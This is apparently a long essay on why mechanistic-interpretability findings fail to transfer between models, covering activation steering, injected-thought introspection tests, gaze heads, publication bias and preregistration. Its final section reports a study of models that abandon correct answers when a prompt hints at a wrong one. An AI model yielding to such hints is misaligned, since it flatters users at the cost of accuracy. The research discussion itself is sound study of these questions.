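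The other two methods insert a representation of a task into a prompt that has no worked examples. One uses the function vectors that Yin and Steinhardt also studied. The other uses task vectors. A task vector is the whole hidden state at one layer, taken from a prompt with worked examples, and it replaces the hidden state at the same layer in the new prompt. Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 word-pair tasks, such as antonyms, capital cities and translations. They compared the resulting accuracy to the model's accuracy on prompts with no examples and with five. They tried every layer, and for function vectors they also tried between 2 and 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64.

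In published replication attempts, many models did not improve and some got worse. Function vectors worked in Llama 2 7B, which earlier work had covered, but were unreliable in Mistral v0.3 7B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Task vectors worked in GPT-J but were unreliable in Pythia 6.9B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

These null results are informative about whether the methods work as tools, but they are weaker evidence about the mechanisms behind the methods. A model could have heads that encode the task even if adding their output at a single layer has no effect, as Yin and Steinhardt apparently found in Pythia-2.8B.

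### Introspection in Llama 3.1 405B

Two write-ups about the same model reach opposite verdicts on whether it can introspect. The experiment comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, who worked with Anthropic's Claude models. The researcher computes a vector v for a concept such as "bread" by subtracting the activations on neutral prompts from those on prompts about bread. While the model reads a question about whether it detects an "injected thought", the researcher changes the activation h at one layer to

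h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. A trial is a strict success if the model does four things:

1. It says that it detects an injection.
2. It names the right concept.
3. It does so immediately, before its own text could give the concept away.
4. It stays coherent throughout.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did all four in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

An independent researcher tried Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and reported in a forum post that the result did not replicate. The main runs injected two concepts ("love" and "all caps") at five strengths from 5 to 18, using layer 84 of 126 to match Lindsey's use of middle-to-late layers. None of the 400 trials was a strict success, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. Further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100, and with smaller steps between strengths, also produced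 no successes.

Llama wrote coherent text that left out the concept at low injection strengths, and named the concept at high strengths, but by then its text had broken down into repetition. The injection clearly affected the model, which rules out the simplest kind of bug, where the injection is never applied.

There were also enough trials to find an effect as large as the one in Claude, provided the researcher tried a combination of concept, strength and prompt version that works. Each combination had 20 trials. If a combination's true success rate were 20%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

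*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) suggests that the forum researcher searched the wrong layers. Lederman and Mahowald tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts at eight layers from 20 to 90. The model claimed to detect an injection most often at layer 30, in 31.7% of coherent answers, and it named the right concept there in 12.9%. At layer 70, it claimed detection in only 4.3%, and correct naming was lowest at layer 80, at 0.7%. The effect was therefore strongest about a quarter of the way up the network, but the forum researcher searched only above the middle. That choice was based on the relative depth used in Claude, which apparently doesn't carry over to Llama.

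The difference in layers explains only part of the disagreement, because the two studies also scored answers differently. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their percentages, whereas the strict criterion counts them as failures. They also kept strengths at which as few as 5% of the answers at some layers were coherent. Their automated grader accepted related words, such as "cold" for "snow", and they didn't require the model to name the concept immediately. The strict success rate at layer 30 could therefore be far below 12.9%.

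| What counts as success | Result in Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| All four strict conditions | 0 of 400 trials at layer 84, and none in further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100 |
| Naming the concept or a related one | 12.9% of coherent answers at layer 30 |
| Claiming to detect an injection | 31.7% of coherent answers at layer 30 |
| Claiming this more often about itself than about another model | Only at some layers |

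The last row comes from a control for false positives. Lederman and Mahowald showed each model a transcript and asked whether the AI in it had received an injection. The model had no evidence about this, but when they injected a concept into it, at many layers it answered yes about the other AI roughly as often as about itself. At one setting, Qwen3-235B answered yes in 16.3% of coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It answered yes more often when asked about itself, so they conclude that a genuine effect remains at some layers. But a port that counted every "yes" as introspection would overstate the effect.

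They also doubt that correct naming is evidence of introspection. When the models named the wrong concept, they most often guessed "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3% of Llama's. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen claimed detection about as often, but from layer 45 or 50 upwards it mentioned the right concept much less. They infer that a model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that the injection later pushes the model towards the right word. Lindsey similarly regards the initial detection as the interesting part, since a model under the influence of a concept vector tends to talk about that concept anyway.

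Lederman and Mahowald call their result a broad replication, and the forum researcher calls theirs a failure. Both descriptions fit their data, but the failure is much narrower than the post's title suggests. Llama seems to match the original finding in part. It shows detection in the lower layers, and its weak identification may not be introspective. The forum researcher tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training, but that needs better evidence than this null result. Applying the strict criterion at layer 30 with many concepts would be a fairer test.

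The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the layer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections by default, although its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection that faded near the output. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A replication on this model that used only the default prompt would have reported a detection rate near zero.

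*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, argues that the detection result isn't just an effect of injection making models say yes. It identifies contrastive preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as the critical stage. Because this technique is common, other developers' models might well acquire the ability too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections accurately, but questions whether they represent their own internal states or only react to an irregularity and then report it. By that criterion, a high detection rate isn't enough, and even the Claude result isn't yet a clear success.

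### Gaze heads in Bunny

Sometimes a later study challenges the null itself. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed the models comic strips with six panels in a row, asked about each panel in turn, and scored every attention head by

score = (1/6) × Σ A(k, k), summed from k = 1 to 6

where A(k, k) is the share of the head's attention that goes to panel k when the question is about panel k. They then forced the 100 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to one panel of their choice. The model described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% when they did the same to random heads and 16.7% for guessing. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) offers some independent support for these heads: of the 32 heads it identified as reading a panel, 23 were in Gandikota and Bau's top 100.

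Gandikota and Bau repeated the procedure in other model families, varying the number of heads and reporting the best result for each model. The encoder in the table is the part of the model that processes the image. Some developers train it with the language model, and others leave it frozen.

| Model | Image encoder | Success with gaze heads | Success with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis1.5-8B | Trained | 68.7% | 13.0% |
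| Qwen2-VL-7B | Trained | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Trained | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Frozen | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Frozen | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | Frozen | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The researchers concluded that the LLaVA family and Bunny have no comparable gaze mechanism. They hypothesized that gaze heads form only when developers train the encoder. Their best evidence was Bunny, which uses a frozen SigLIP encoder, while Ovis's developers fine-tuned an encoder of the same type.

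Calling the LLaVA results a null result is questionable. LLaVA-1.5 scored more than twice the chance rate and almost three times its random control, so "partial match" would be a better description. The appendix first states that gaze heads beat random heads by a wide margin in each of the other architectures it compares, including both LLaVAs, but later states that LLaVA-NeXT's gaze heads barely beat random heads.

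Bunny's score of 8.3% is odd for a different reason. A model that ignored the intervention and always described the same panel would score about 16.7%. Bunny must have given many answers that matched no panel, or systematically described the wrong ones. The judge counted incoherent answers as failures, and the 0.0% for random heads suggests that the intervention often damaged the output. Bunny's low score therefore looks more like the result of a broken run than evidence that the model lacks gaze heads.

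Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, reran Bunny on 150 of the 500 comic strips that Gandikota and Bau released. With the panels in a grid, heads selected by the published score steered Bunny to the correct panel 40.8% of the time, compared with 22.5% for one random set of heads. With the panels in a single row, the figures were 38.3% and 4.2%. As preregistered, Das reports these results separately from a criticism of the scoring method, so that weaknesses in one can't affect the other.

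Das proposes that an image-processing step removed most of the comic strip before the model received it. Many models accept only square images, so their software enlarges the strip until its shorter side fits and then crops the centre, which leaves half of each of the two middle panels. Gandikota and Bau had found this problem themselves and fixed it by squashing the whole strip into a square. LLaVA-1.5's score with 100 heads then rose from 17.8% to 24.7%. Without the fix, they would have had a false null result for LLaVA too.

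When Das deliberately cropped the strips for Bunny, success fell from 38.3% to 15.8%, and the head scores became no more concentrated than with shuffled panel labels. Cropping can therefore make gaze heads seem to disappear from Bunny. But Das can't show that the strips were cropped in the original experiment, and acknowledges this. Bunny also scored about at chance on the cropped strips, whereas its score in the original experiment was well below chance.

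Das points out that Gandikota and Bau name Ovis, InternVL and LLaVA as the families they fixed, but not Bunny. In the same appendix, however, they say their code applies the fix whenever it detects a "SigLIP-style" image processor, and Bunny has a SigLIP encoder. The fix may therefore have covered Bunny, in which case something else caused the low score. But the wording may refer only to Ovis, which also uses SigLIP. Outsiders can't check, because according to Das the released code covers only one model family and doesn't include Bunny.

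Das lists two remaining differences in setup: the smaller sample, and resizing each panel to 448 pixels square before putting the strip together. There are others, including how answers were scored. Gandikota and Bau used a language model to judge which panel an answer described, while Das compared the words of the answer with the panel's caption. Das's method counts an answer that matches no caption as a failure, so the difference in scoring probably doesn't explain why the rerun scored higher.

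The rerun has a bigger problem with Qwen2-VL, where the original method had clearly worked. Heads chosen by Das's version of the published score steered that model only 17.5% of the time, compared with 66.2% in the original. The model could still be steered, because heads chosen by a variant that divides the score by each head's total attention to the image succeeded 35% to 70% of the time, depending on the panel. Das compressed Qwen2-VL's weights to 4 bits, which may have distorted the published score, but ran Bunny at 16 bits. Whatever the cause, the two studies disagree about a positive result as well as the null, so cropping can't be the whole explanation.

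The claim that Bunny has no such heads is probably wrong. One working demonstration is enough to refute it, and on the single-row layout the gap between the chosen heads and the random ones was large. The grid result is less certain because it relies on one random set, and Das found elsewhere that scores can vary widely between such sets. The weaker claim, that models with frozen encoders are harder to steer, may still be true. Bunny's scores in the rerun are close to the 35% to 39% that Gandikota and Bau found for the LLaVA models and well below the 63% to 69% for models with trained encoders. But comparing scores across the two pipelines is risky because they gave different results for Qwen2-VL, and Das didn't rerun LLaVA.

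### A Llama run that counted neither way

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested a strong version of the claim that a head selects a computation. Quirke asked whether moving a head's activation into another prompt would also move the requested operation, given that removing the head hurts the task, a probe can read the operation from the activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. The full test covered about 8 of 15 combinations of three models and five types of problem.

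Quirke found no clean transfer of a computation in any of the tested cases. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was adding and subtracting clock times. When Quirke took a head's activation from an addition prompt and put it into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats. But the increase was larger, 1.338 nats, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The activation had carried over something about the prompt in general rather than the operation.

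The attempt to extend this to another model involved arithmetic in two steps, such as (a + b) × c. Quirke estimated the direction in activation space that separates plus from minus in the first step, then added it to make the model perform the other operation. A run counted only if it met four conditions:

1. The model answered enough of the problems correctly without any intervention.
2. Replacing the prompt itself changed the answer as expected.
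3. At least one strength of the intervention left answers intact when the operation was already the intended one.
4. That strength measurably changed the output.

Qwen passed. It gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. Zero successes don't prove a rate of zero, so Quirke calculated an upper limit. With no successes in n independent trials, the 95% confidence interval used here ends at

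upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 32 this is 10.9%, well below the 30% effect that Quirke had decided beforehand to look for. A second type of problem, (a + b) + c, gave the same result.

The Llama run failed its checks before any injection. Quirke reports it as "neither a positive nor a negative" and makes no claim about how the two models compare on these problems. This is the right way to report an invalid run, but the paper doesn't specify which check failed. That would be useful to know because another researcher should try easier problems if Llama couldn't solve these, but look for a bug if replacing the prompt didn't change the answer.

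Quirke also qualifies the null result on Qwen. For the multiplication problems, the intervention was strong enough to change the output in one direction but had almost no effect in the other, so the two sets of 32 trials aren't equally convincing. The positive controls were also only partly relevant. A known function vector raised Qwen's success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for a different task. Quirke's own experiment resembled the second case, because the intervention had to override an instruction. Overriding did work in a tiny model trained for the purpose, raising success from 4% to 94%, but only one of three training seeds had developed a state strong enough to test.

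### What a credible null needs

When a finding fails to replicate in another model, these cases suggest checking whether that model can do the task in the exact format of the test and whether its output stays coherent during the intervention. A score well below chance, like Bunny's, is a sign that one of these conditions was not met.

The same code should also find the effect in a model where it is known to exist. Da Silva and colleagues could do this by reproducing DoLa's gain in Llama 7B. The forum researcher couldn't rerun the original introspection experiment because Claude's weights aren't public, but could have used an open model in which the effect had been reported. This control also has to resemble the test. Gandikota and Bau's method worked in several models, but each model family needs its own code for preparing images, so success in one family doesn't validate the code for another.

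Inputs have to match after preprocessing. For Bunny, looking at one processed comic strip would have shown whether the software had cropped it. For text models, the equivalent check is to inspect the final tokens, including any formatting the software adds around the prompt. Numerical precision also has to match, which is a concern for both the forum researcher and Das because they used compressed weights.

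Finally, the test must have been able to detect the effect, which depends on both the number of trials and where the researcher looked. Quirke's formula gives an upper limit of 0.9% for the forum researcher's 0 successes in 400 trials. That limit applies to the average success rate across the two concepts and five strengths at layer 84. It is not a limit on introspection in Llama as a whole, because it contains no information about layer 30.

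| Null result | Could the model do the task? | Did a positive control succeed? | Did the setup match? | Could the test have detected the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa in most models outside the original family | Yes | Yes, in Llama 7B | Yes, with corrected scoring | Yes, for gains like Llama 7B's |
| Strict introspection in Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, at low strengths | No, though the injection changed the text | Partly: compressed weights and different injection software | Only for two concepts in the upper layers |
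| Gaze heads in Bunny | Doubtful, given the score below chance | Yes, in other families | Disputed | Yes, if the whole strip reached the model |
| Two-step arithmetic in Qwen | Yes | Only in easier or artificial settings | Yes | Yes, for success rates above 10.9% |

The DoLa failures hold up best under these checks. The Qwen null result holds for large effects at the layer Quirke tested, and the introspection null result holds only for the settings in the forum post.

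When a port succeeds, researchers can skip some of this work, because finding the effect shows that the test can detect it. They still need controls against false positives, as Quirke's clock-time example shows. But a researcher whose port fails has to validate the model, the code and the search before the result means much, and may reasonably decide to spend the time on another project.

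## How often do failed transfers go unreported?

Nobody knows how often failed ports go unreported, because nobody has counted the attempts. Researchers don't have to register a port before they run it, and there appears to be no published survey or audit that estimates how many ports they try and abandon. A community tracker lists GPT-Neo's handling of the IOI task as an open problem, but it covers only the projects that people choose to enter.

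Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) say in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that replications and negative results often end up in blog posts, Twitter threads, forum posts and private messages, where other researchers have trouble finding them. They add that checking someone else's result takes time and brings little prestige. Both points give reason to expect unreported failures, but the paper argues for a new reviewing system and does not measure how common those failures are.

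### What the published success rate can show

Suppose that a share p of attempted ports succeed. Researchers publish a success with probability s and a failure with probability f. Then

published success share = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose, hypothetically, that researchers attempt 100 ports and half succeed. If they publish 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers see 40 successes and 5 failures, a success rate of 89% instead of the true 50%. Readers would also see 89% if that were the true rate and researchers published successes and failures equally often, so they can't tell from the published success rate alone how many failures went unreported.

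The reason is easier to see if we write the formula as odds:

published successes / published failures = (p / (1 − p)) × (s / f)

Readers observe only the left-hand side, which is 8 in this example. Many combinations on the right-hand side multiply to 8:

| True success rate (p) | How much likelier researchers are to publish a success (s / f) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 32 times |
| 50% | 8 times |
| 67% | 4 times |
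| 80% | 2 times |
| 89% | Equally likely |

The published share therefore can't reveal bias by itself. Collecting more papers doesn't help, because the same selection affects them all. To estimate p, researchers have to track down ports that never became papers, or run a new set of ports and publish every result.

We don't even know what share of published ports failed. Nobody seems to have sorted them by outcome, and the count would depend on how one treats partial matches such as the Pythia port of the IOI circuit.

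### How flexible criteria turn failures into successes

A failed port can also reach the literature as a success. Suppose the target model lacks the mechanism, but the team has five possible criteria for success, such as different faithfulness formulas and thresholds. Each has a 20% chance of giving a pass anyway. If the criteria are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

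Real criteria would overlap because the team applies them to the same model and often to the same circuit. If they overlapped completely, the chance would stay at 20%, so the true figure is probably in between.

Even so, the 67% illustrates how the two problems combine. In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 ports failed. If the teams counted any pass as a success, they would count about 34 of these failures as successes. They would publish 27 of them along with the 40 genuine successes, but fewer than two of the other failures. The published success rate would rise from 89% to 98%, and 40% of the published successes would be false. A survey of only abandoned projects would miss those 27 ports because they were published.

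*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much choice researchers have when looking for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The study preregistered a grid of settings, all taken from published implementations. These included the method for scoring connections, ablation type, altered prompts, performance measure and size threshold. After one scoring method crashed, 15,840 combinations remained.

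Mahale crossed every measure with the other settings, and more than half of the combinations (52.3%) produced no circuit that met the threshold rule. This share depended heavily on the measure: it was 78% for sufficiency, which measures what the circuit can do by itself, but only 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures what the model loses without the circuit. A researcher who found nothing under sufficiency could therefore nearly always have found a circuit by switching to comprehensiveness.

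The circuits also led to different conclusions. Mahale reduced each one to a short statement of its size and which part of the network it mostly used. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed a large circuit in the early layers, and the second most common placed a small one in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from size. Among circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The discovery methods therefore pick up something real, but two teams with reasonable settings could disagree about where the circuit is.

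This study covers one model and one task, and it doesn't port a finding to another model. It shows only that researchers could choose a favourable setting, not that they do. But porting a finding adds more choices, including which model to use and which parts of the original claim to test.

### Traces in the interpretability literature

Studies that test many models and report every result give some protection against selective reporting. Trott's study of previous-token heads, for example, used every available training run of four Pythia sizes, so readers would notice if one were missing. Trott also links to the code and data needed to reproduce the analysis. When a team assembles its own list of models, readers can't tell whether it tried others and dropped them.

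Such studies can find much lower success rates than the original papers suggest, as the steering-methods study did for DoLa. But that rate can't be used as p in the formula, because steering methods aren't circuits and the researchers had set out to test whether the methods were reliable across models. A paper that reports every result may itself have been easier to publish because its overall result was interesting.

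A search of titles and abstracts would miss other failures. Tang and colleagues' failed search for a removal circuit is mostly in an appendix, and the GPT-Neo results are in a list of open problems and a forum comment. Researchers do record some failures, then, so f isn't zero if informal posts count as publication, but we can't tell from these cases how many researchers recorded nothing. The abstract of *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes findings that don't generalise as one of the field's recurring pitfalls, but doesn't put a number on them.

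A 2026 audit examined causal claims in interpretability papers. It began with 10 papers and now includes a sample of 30, which two people coded independently. They looked for the assumptions a paper needs before an experiment such as an ablation can support a causal claim. None of the 30 papers had a section devoted to these assumptions, and between 19 and 26 offered a score such as faithfulness instead, depending on how the coders' disagreements are settled. These counts don't measure how often failed transfers go unreported.

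The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders read only the abstracts and basic information for the 30 papers, and a section on assumptions would normally be in the main text. More importantly for ports, the audit examined how published papers support their claims and did not cover what researchers had tried and left out. It gives some reason to worry that a port with a high faithfulness score could pass as a full match, but it contains no estimate of unreported ports.

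### Evidence from other fields

The best evidence on unreported results comes from a case where researchers had a complete list of studies. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced what happened to 221 studies from 2002 to 2012, using the archive of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS). TESS is a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review.

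| Result, as the authors described it | Share of all studies | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (most or all hypotheses supported) | 41% | About 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | About 50% |
| Null (most or all hypotheses not supported) | 22% | 20% |

Null results made up more than a fifth of the studies but less than a tenth of the published articles. Strong results were about three times as likely to be published as null ones, so s / f was about 3. If the same ratio applied to ports, a published success rate of 89% would correspond to a true rate of about 73%. There is no particular reason to think it does, but the calculation shows roughly how much a bias of this size would matter.

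Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, so most were lost before an editor could see them. Among the studies that were written up, Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between the strength of the result and publication. They also classified 26 detailed emails from researchers who had obtained null results and not written a paper about them. Fifteen believed that the result had no chance of publication, nine had moved on to other projects, and two had eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

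The author's decision should matter at least as much in interpretability, where anyone can post a preprint or forum comment without an editor's approval. TESS researchers had to win a competitive grant, which gave them a reason to publish whatever they found. Someone who spends an afternoon looking for induction heads in a new model has done much less work and can drop the project more easily. But a forum comment also takes much less work to write than a journal article, so it's hard to say whether f should be higher or lower for ports.

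Medicine shows a similar pattern. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

The largest contrast comes from psychology. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 standard papers. Of the Registered Reports, 44% had positive results, compared with 96% of the standard papers, according to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023).

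Unpublished failures probably don't explain the whole gap between 44% and 96%. By the formula, a true success rate of 44% would become a published rate of 96% only if researchers were about 31 times as likely to publish a success as a failure. In the TESS studies, they were about 3 times as likely. Flexible analysis could explain part of the difference, because researchers can turn some failures into positive results instead of leaving them unpublished. The two groups of papers may also have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues found their standard papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis" and did not match them to the Registered Reports by topic.

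In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O’Mahony (2023) used better matching, pairing each of 170 Registered Reports with two standard papers, and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the Registered Reports. The format may not be the cause, since researchers who choose it may differ from those who don't. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 studies that had been preregistered in the ordinary way with 193 similar studies that hadn't, and did not find a lower proportion of positive results in the preregistered studies.

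Ports also differ from psychology experiments in ways that could push the true success rate up or down. A researcher who ports a circuit starts from a mechanism already found in one model, which should make success more likely than for a new hypothesis. But a circuit has many parts, and the chance that all of them recur may be low. Most of the psychology results come from statistical tests with a conventional threshold, but researchers have no agreed threshold for a successful port. The psychology figures show that a published success rate above 90% can exist alongside a much lower rate under other publishing rules, but they don't establish the rate for ports.

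Evidence from machine learning is closer to the subject but less direct. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. 93% of the articles claimed to do better than traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse. But weak comparisons could also account for many of the reported successes, so the review doesn't show how many failures went unpublished and how many were reported as successes. Similarly, when researchers port circuits, random controls that are too easy to beat can make a failed transfer look successful.

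*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) criticizes machine learning in general for publishing almost only positive results. It defines a negative result as a failure to reject the usual null hypothesis. Many ports don't involve a formal hypothesis test, so they would need a different definition.

### Innocent explanations

Published failures may be rare because researchers attempt few ports. Circuit analysis is slow, and a newcomer has more to gain from describing a new mechanism than from checking an old one in another model. If researchers had attempted ten ports of some circuit and the true success rate were 80%, we would expect two failures. But there would be an 11% chance of no failures, even if researchers published every result.

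Bugs may also cause many of the failures. In Mahale's study, all 220 runs with one of the seven scoring methods crashed because of an error in the software library. Those runs are invalid, so a researcher who drops a port after finding such a bug isn't hiding a null result. Lee separates failures of method from sound null results and adds a category for cases where nobody can tell which it was. A large share of abandoned ports might belong in that category.

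This explanation doesn't fully rule out bias, because researchers tend to look harder for bugs when they don't get the result they expected. Bugs like Huang's faulty ablation can also create successes. If researchers discard the failures caused by bugs but keep the successes caused by bugs, the record becomes biased, even though they were right to discard each broken run.

Limited computing power also restricts which models a team can test, as it did for Tigges and colleagues. If the team rules out the largest models before seeing any results, it has no failures on those models to report.

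These explanations lead to different predictions. If researchers attempt few ports, they should have few abandoned projects to describe in interviews. If bugs are the main cause, researchers should often be able to name a check that failed. If the cause is limited computing power, the missing models should mostly be large ones that the team ruled out at the start. Published papers don't contain enough information to test these predictions, but the researchers who did the work could often supply it.

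### How an audit could estimate the number

An audit would need a list of ports that doesn't depend on their results. Franco and colleagues had the TESS archive, and the closest equivalent for ports would be a set of project plans. Funders, mentorship programmes and university courses may have proposals that name a mechanism and a target model. The auditors could take all of these proposals from a fixed period, leaving out the last year or two because those projects may still be in progress. They would have to check how many projects began, because researchers may drop a proposal before running anything.

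A list based on proposals would miss informal attempts. The auditors could therefore add a second sample of researchers who had published on circuits or released code for finding them. They should report the two samples separately, because people who have published may have a different success rate from students on a course. In both samples, they should count each claim tested in each target model as one port. A project that tests a circuit in six models contributes six ports, although their results aren't independent.

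Two coders would then classify each port as a match, partial match, null result, invalid run or unclear case, where possible without knowing whether it had been published. Franco and colleagues relied on how researchers described their own results, and their coders agreed about 90% of the time. That was sensible for their question, because researchers' views of a result affect whether they write it up. For ports, the coders should record the researchers' verdict and also make their own from the measurements, because researchers can present a partial match as a full one in an abstract.

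The coding rules would need a trial run first. In the audit of causal claims, the two coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether authors had disclosed their assumptions. Corrected for chance, their agreement score was 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Reading full papers and agreeing on examples beforehand would probably help. The coders should also record whether each result appeared in the main text, an appendix, a forum post, a code repository or nowhere.

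The survey of authors matters most, and its wording should make it easy to admit that nothing came of a project. Franco and colleagues sent a short, friendly email that asked whether the results had appeared anywhere and, if not, whether the researcher could briefly summarise them. An email about ports could add a few questions:

- Which models did you test, including any that you left out of the write-up?
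- What result would have counted as a success, and did you decide this before you saw the data?
- Could the model do the task, and did your code find the mechanism in the source model?
- Why did you stop, or decide not to publish?

Some researchers won't reply, and those whose ports failed may be less likely to. The auditors can bound the answer by calculating it twice, first assuming that all the missing ports succeeded and then that they all failed. Suppose they have 100 valid ports and learn the outcomes of 80. Of these, 48 succeeded and 32 failed, and researchers published 36 of the successes and 8 of the failures. The other 20 are unpublished and their outcomes are unknown.

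| | If all 20 unknown ports succeeded | If all 20 failed |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (p) | 68% | 48% |
| Share of successes published (s) | 53% | 75% |
| Share of failures published (f) | 25% | 15% |
| s / f | 2.1 | 4.9 |

The published success rate is 82% in both cases. Even with a fifth of the answers missing, the auditors could conclude that successes in this sample were at least twice as likely as failures to be published, but they would need to allow for sampling error before generalising to other ports.

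To avoid relying on anyone's memory, a team could choose published mechanisms at random, port each one to a fixed list of models and publish every result. This would give an estimate of p, and the team could divide the published odds of success by the odds in its own sample to estimate s / f. The project would be expensive, and a careful team with plenty of computing power might succeed more often than the researchers whose attempts went unreported.

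## Setting the success criteria before the experiment

Auditors have to reconstruct what researchers tried, sometimes years later. Preregistration records much of this at the start. Researchers write down their hypotheses, measures, analysis and pass or fail rules before they see any results, and deposit the plan on a website that time-stamps it, such as the Open Science Framework. They can still depart from the plan, as long as they report what they changed and why.

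Registered reports add peer review of the plan and a commitment to publish if the researchers follow that plan. Reviewers can therefore catch a design flaw before anyone runs the experiment.

### What each practice prevents

| Form of selective reporting | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| A null result stays unpublished | A public plan shows that someone intended to run the port | The journal has already agreed to publish |
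| A team leaves out models where the port failed | Readers can compare the models in the paper with those in the plan | Reviewers make the same comparison before publication |
| A team picks the measure or threshold afterwards | The plan fixes both | The plan fixes both, and reviewers can reject weak ones |
| A partial match appears as a full one | The plan helps if it defines a partial match | Reviewers can insist on a definition and check the abstract against it |

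Ordinary preregistration is least effective against unpublished null results. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) mentions that researchers can keep a plan private until they finish the study, so someone who abandons a port may never reveal that there was a plan. A plan also does little good if nobody compares it with the paper, which may partly explain why van den Akker and colleagues found no fewer positive results among preregistered psychology studies than among others.

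Preregistration reached language research late. A parapsychology journal introduced it in the mid-1970s, and medicine and psychology later adopted it widely. Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP) and found only four that mentioned it. They proposed questions for researchers to answer in advance about their hypotheses, variables, settings, data and analysis, and urged journals to offer registered reports. Machine-learning researchers held workshops on preregistration at two large conferences, ICCV in 2019 and NeurIPS in 2021. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) saw no sign that the workshops had changed what researchers do. By 2026, however, some interpretability researchers were setting their rules in advance, and their papers show what happens when a rule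 fails.

### A failed control in Tulu

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why language models give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". They traced much of this behaviour to a few attention heads. Reader heads attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option, while writer heads usually attend elsewhere but have a large effect on the answer.

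They also asked why the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, makes models more susceptible to hints. They measured susceptibility as how much a hint in the prompt raises the probability of the wrong option. For Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, they compared the final checkpoint with the one just before reinforcement learning. Porting a finding between these checkpoints is easy because the final one starts from the earlier one's weights, so layer 12 in one corresponds to layer 12 in the other.

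The main experiment ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, the ones directly below the lowest layer with a reader head. If those layers explain the difference, the swap should make each checkpoint about as susceptible as the other. The measure was

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own)

where S_own is a checkpoint's normal susceptibility, S_swapped is its susceptibility after the swap, and S_donor is that of the checkpoint that supplied the attention patterns. Suppose two checkpoints score 0.30 and 0.36, and the swap raises the first to 0.34. Then M = 0.04 / 0.06 ≈ 0.67, so the swap moved two thirds of the difference.

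Gupta and colleagues decided beforehand to call transfer substantial if M was at least 0.6, partial from 0.3 to 0.6, and null below 0.3. They also counted a result as null if its confidence interval included zero. That rule is debatable, because an M of 0.7 with an interval wide enough to include zero is inconclusive and doesn't show that nothing transferred. Wide intervals are a risk here because the checkpoints in one of their tests differed in susceptibility by only about 0.06, so an error of 0.01 would change M by about 0.17.

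The swap gave an M of 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions in Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo. Swapping any six layers might have a similar effect just by disturbing the model, so the researchers also swapped other sets of layers, some of them random. Their rule required the middle-layer swap to give an M more than twice that of the strongest control with no middle or reader layers. In Tulu, those controls therefore had to stay below about 0.36. Two random sets reached 0.63 to 0.74, so the test failed.

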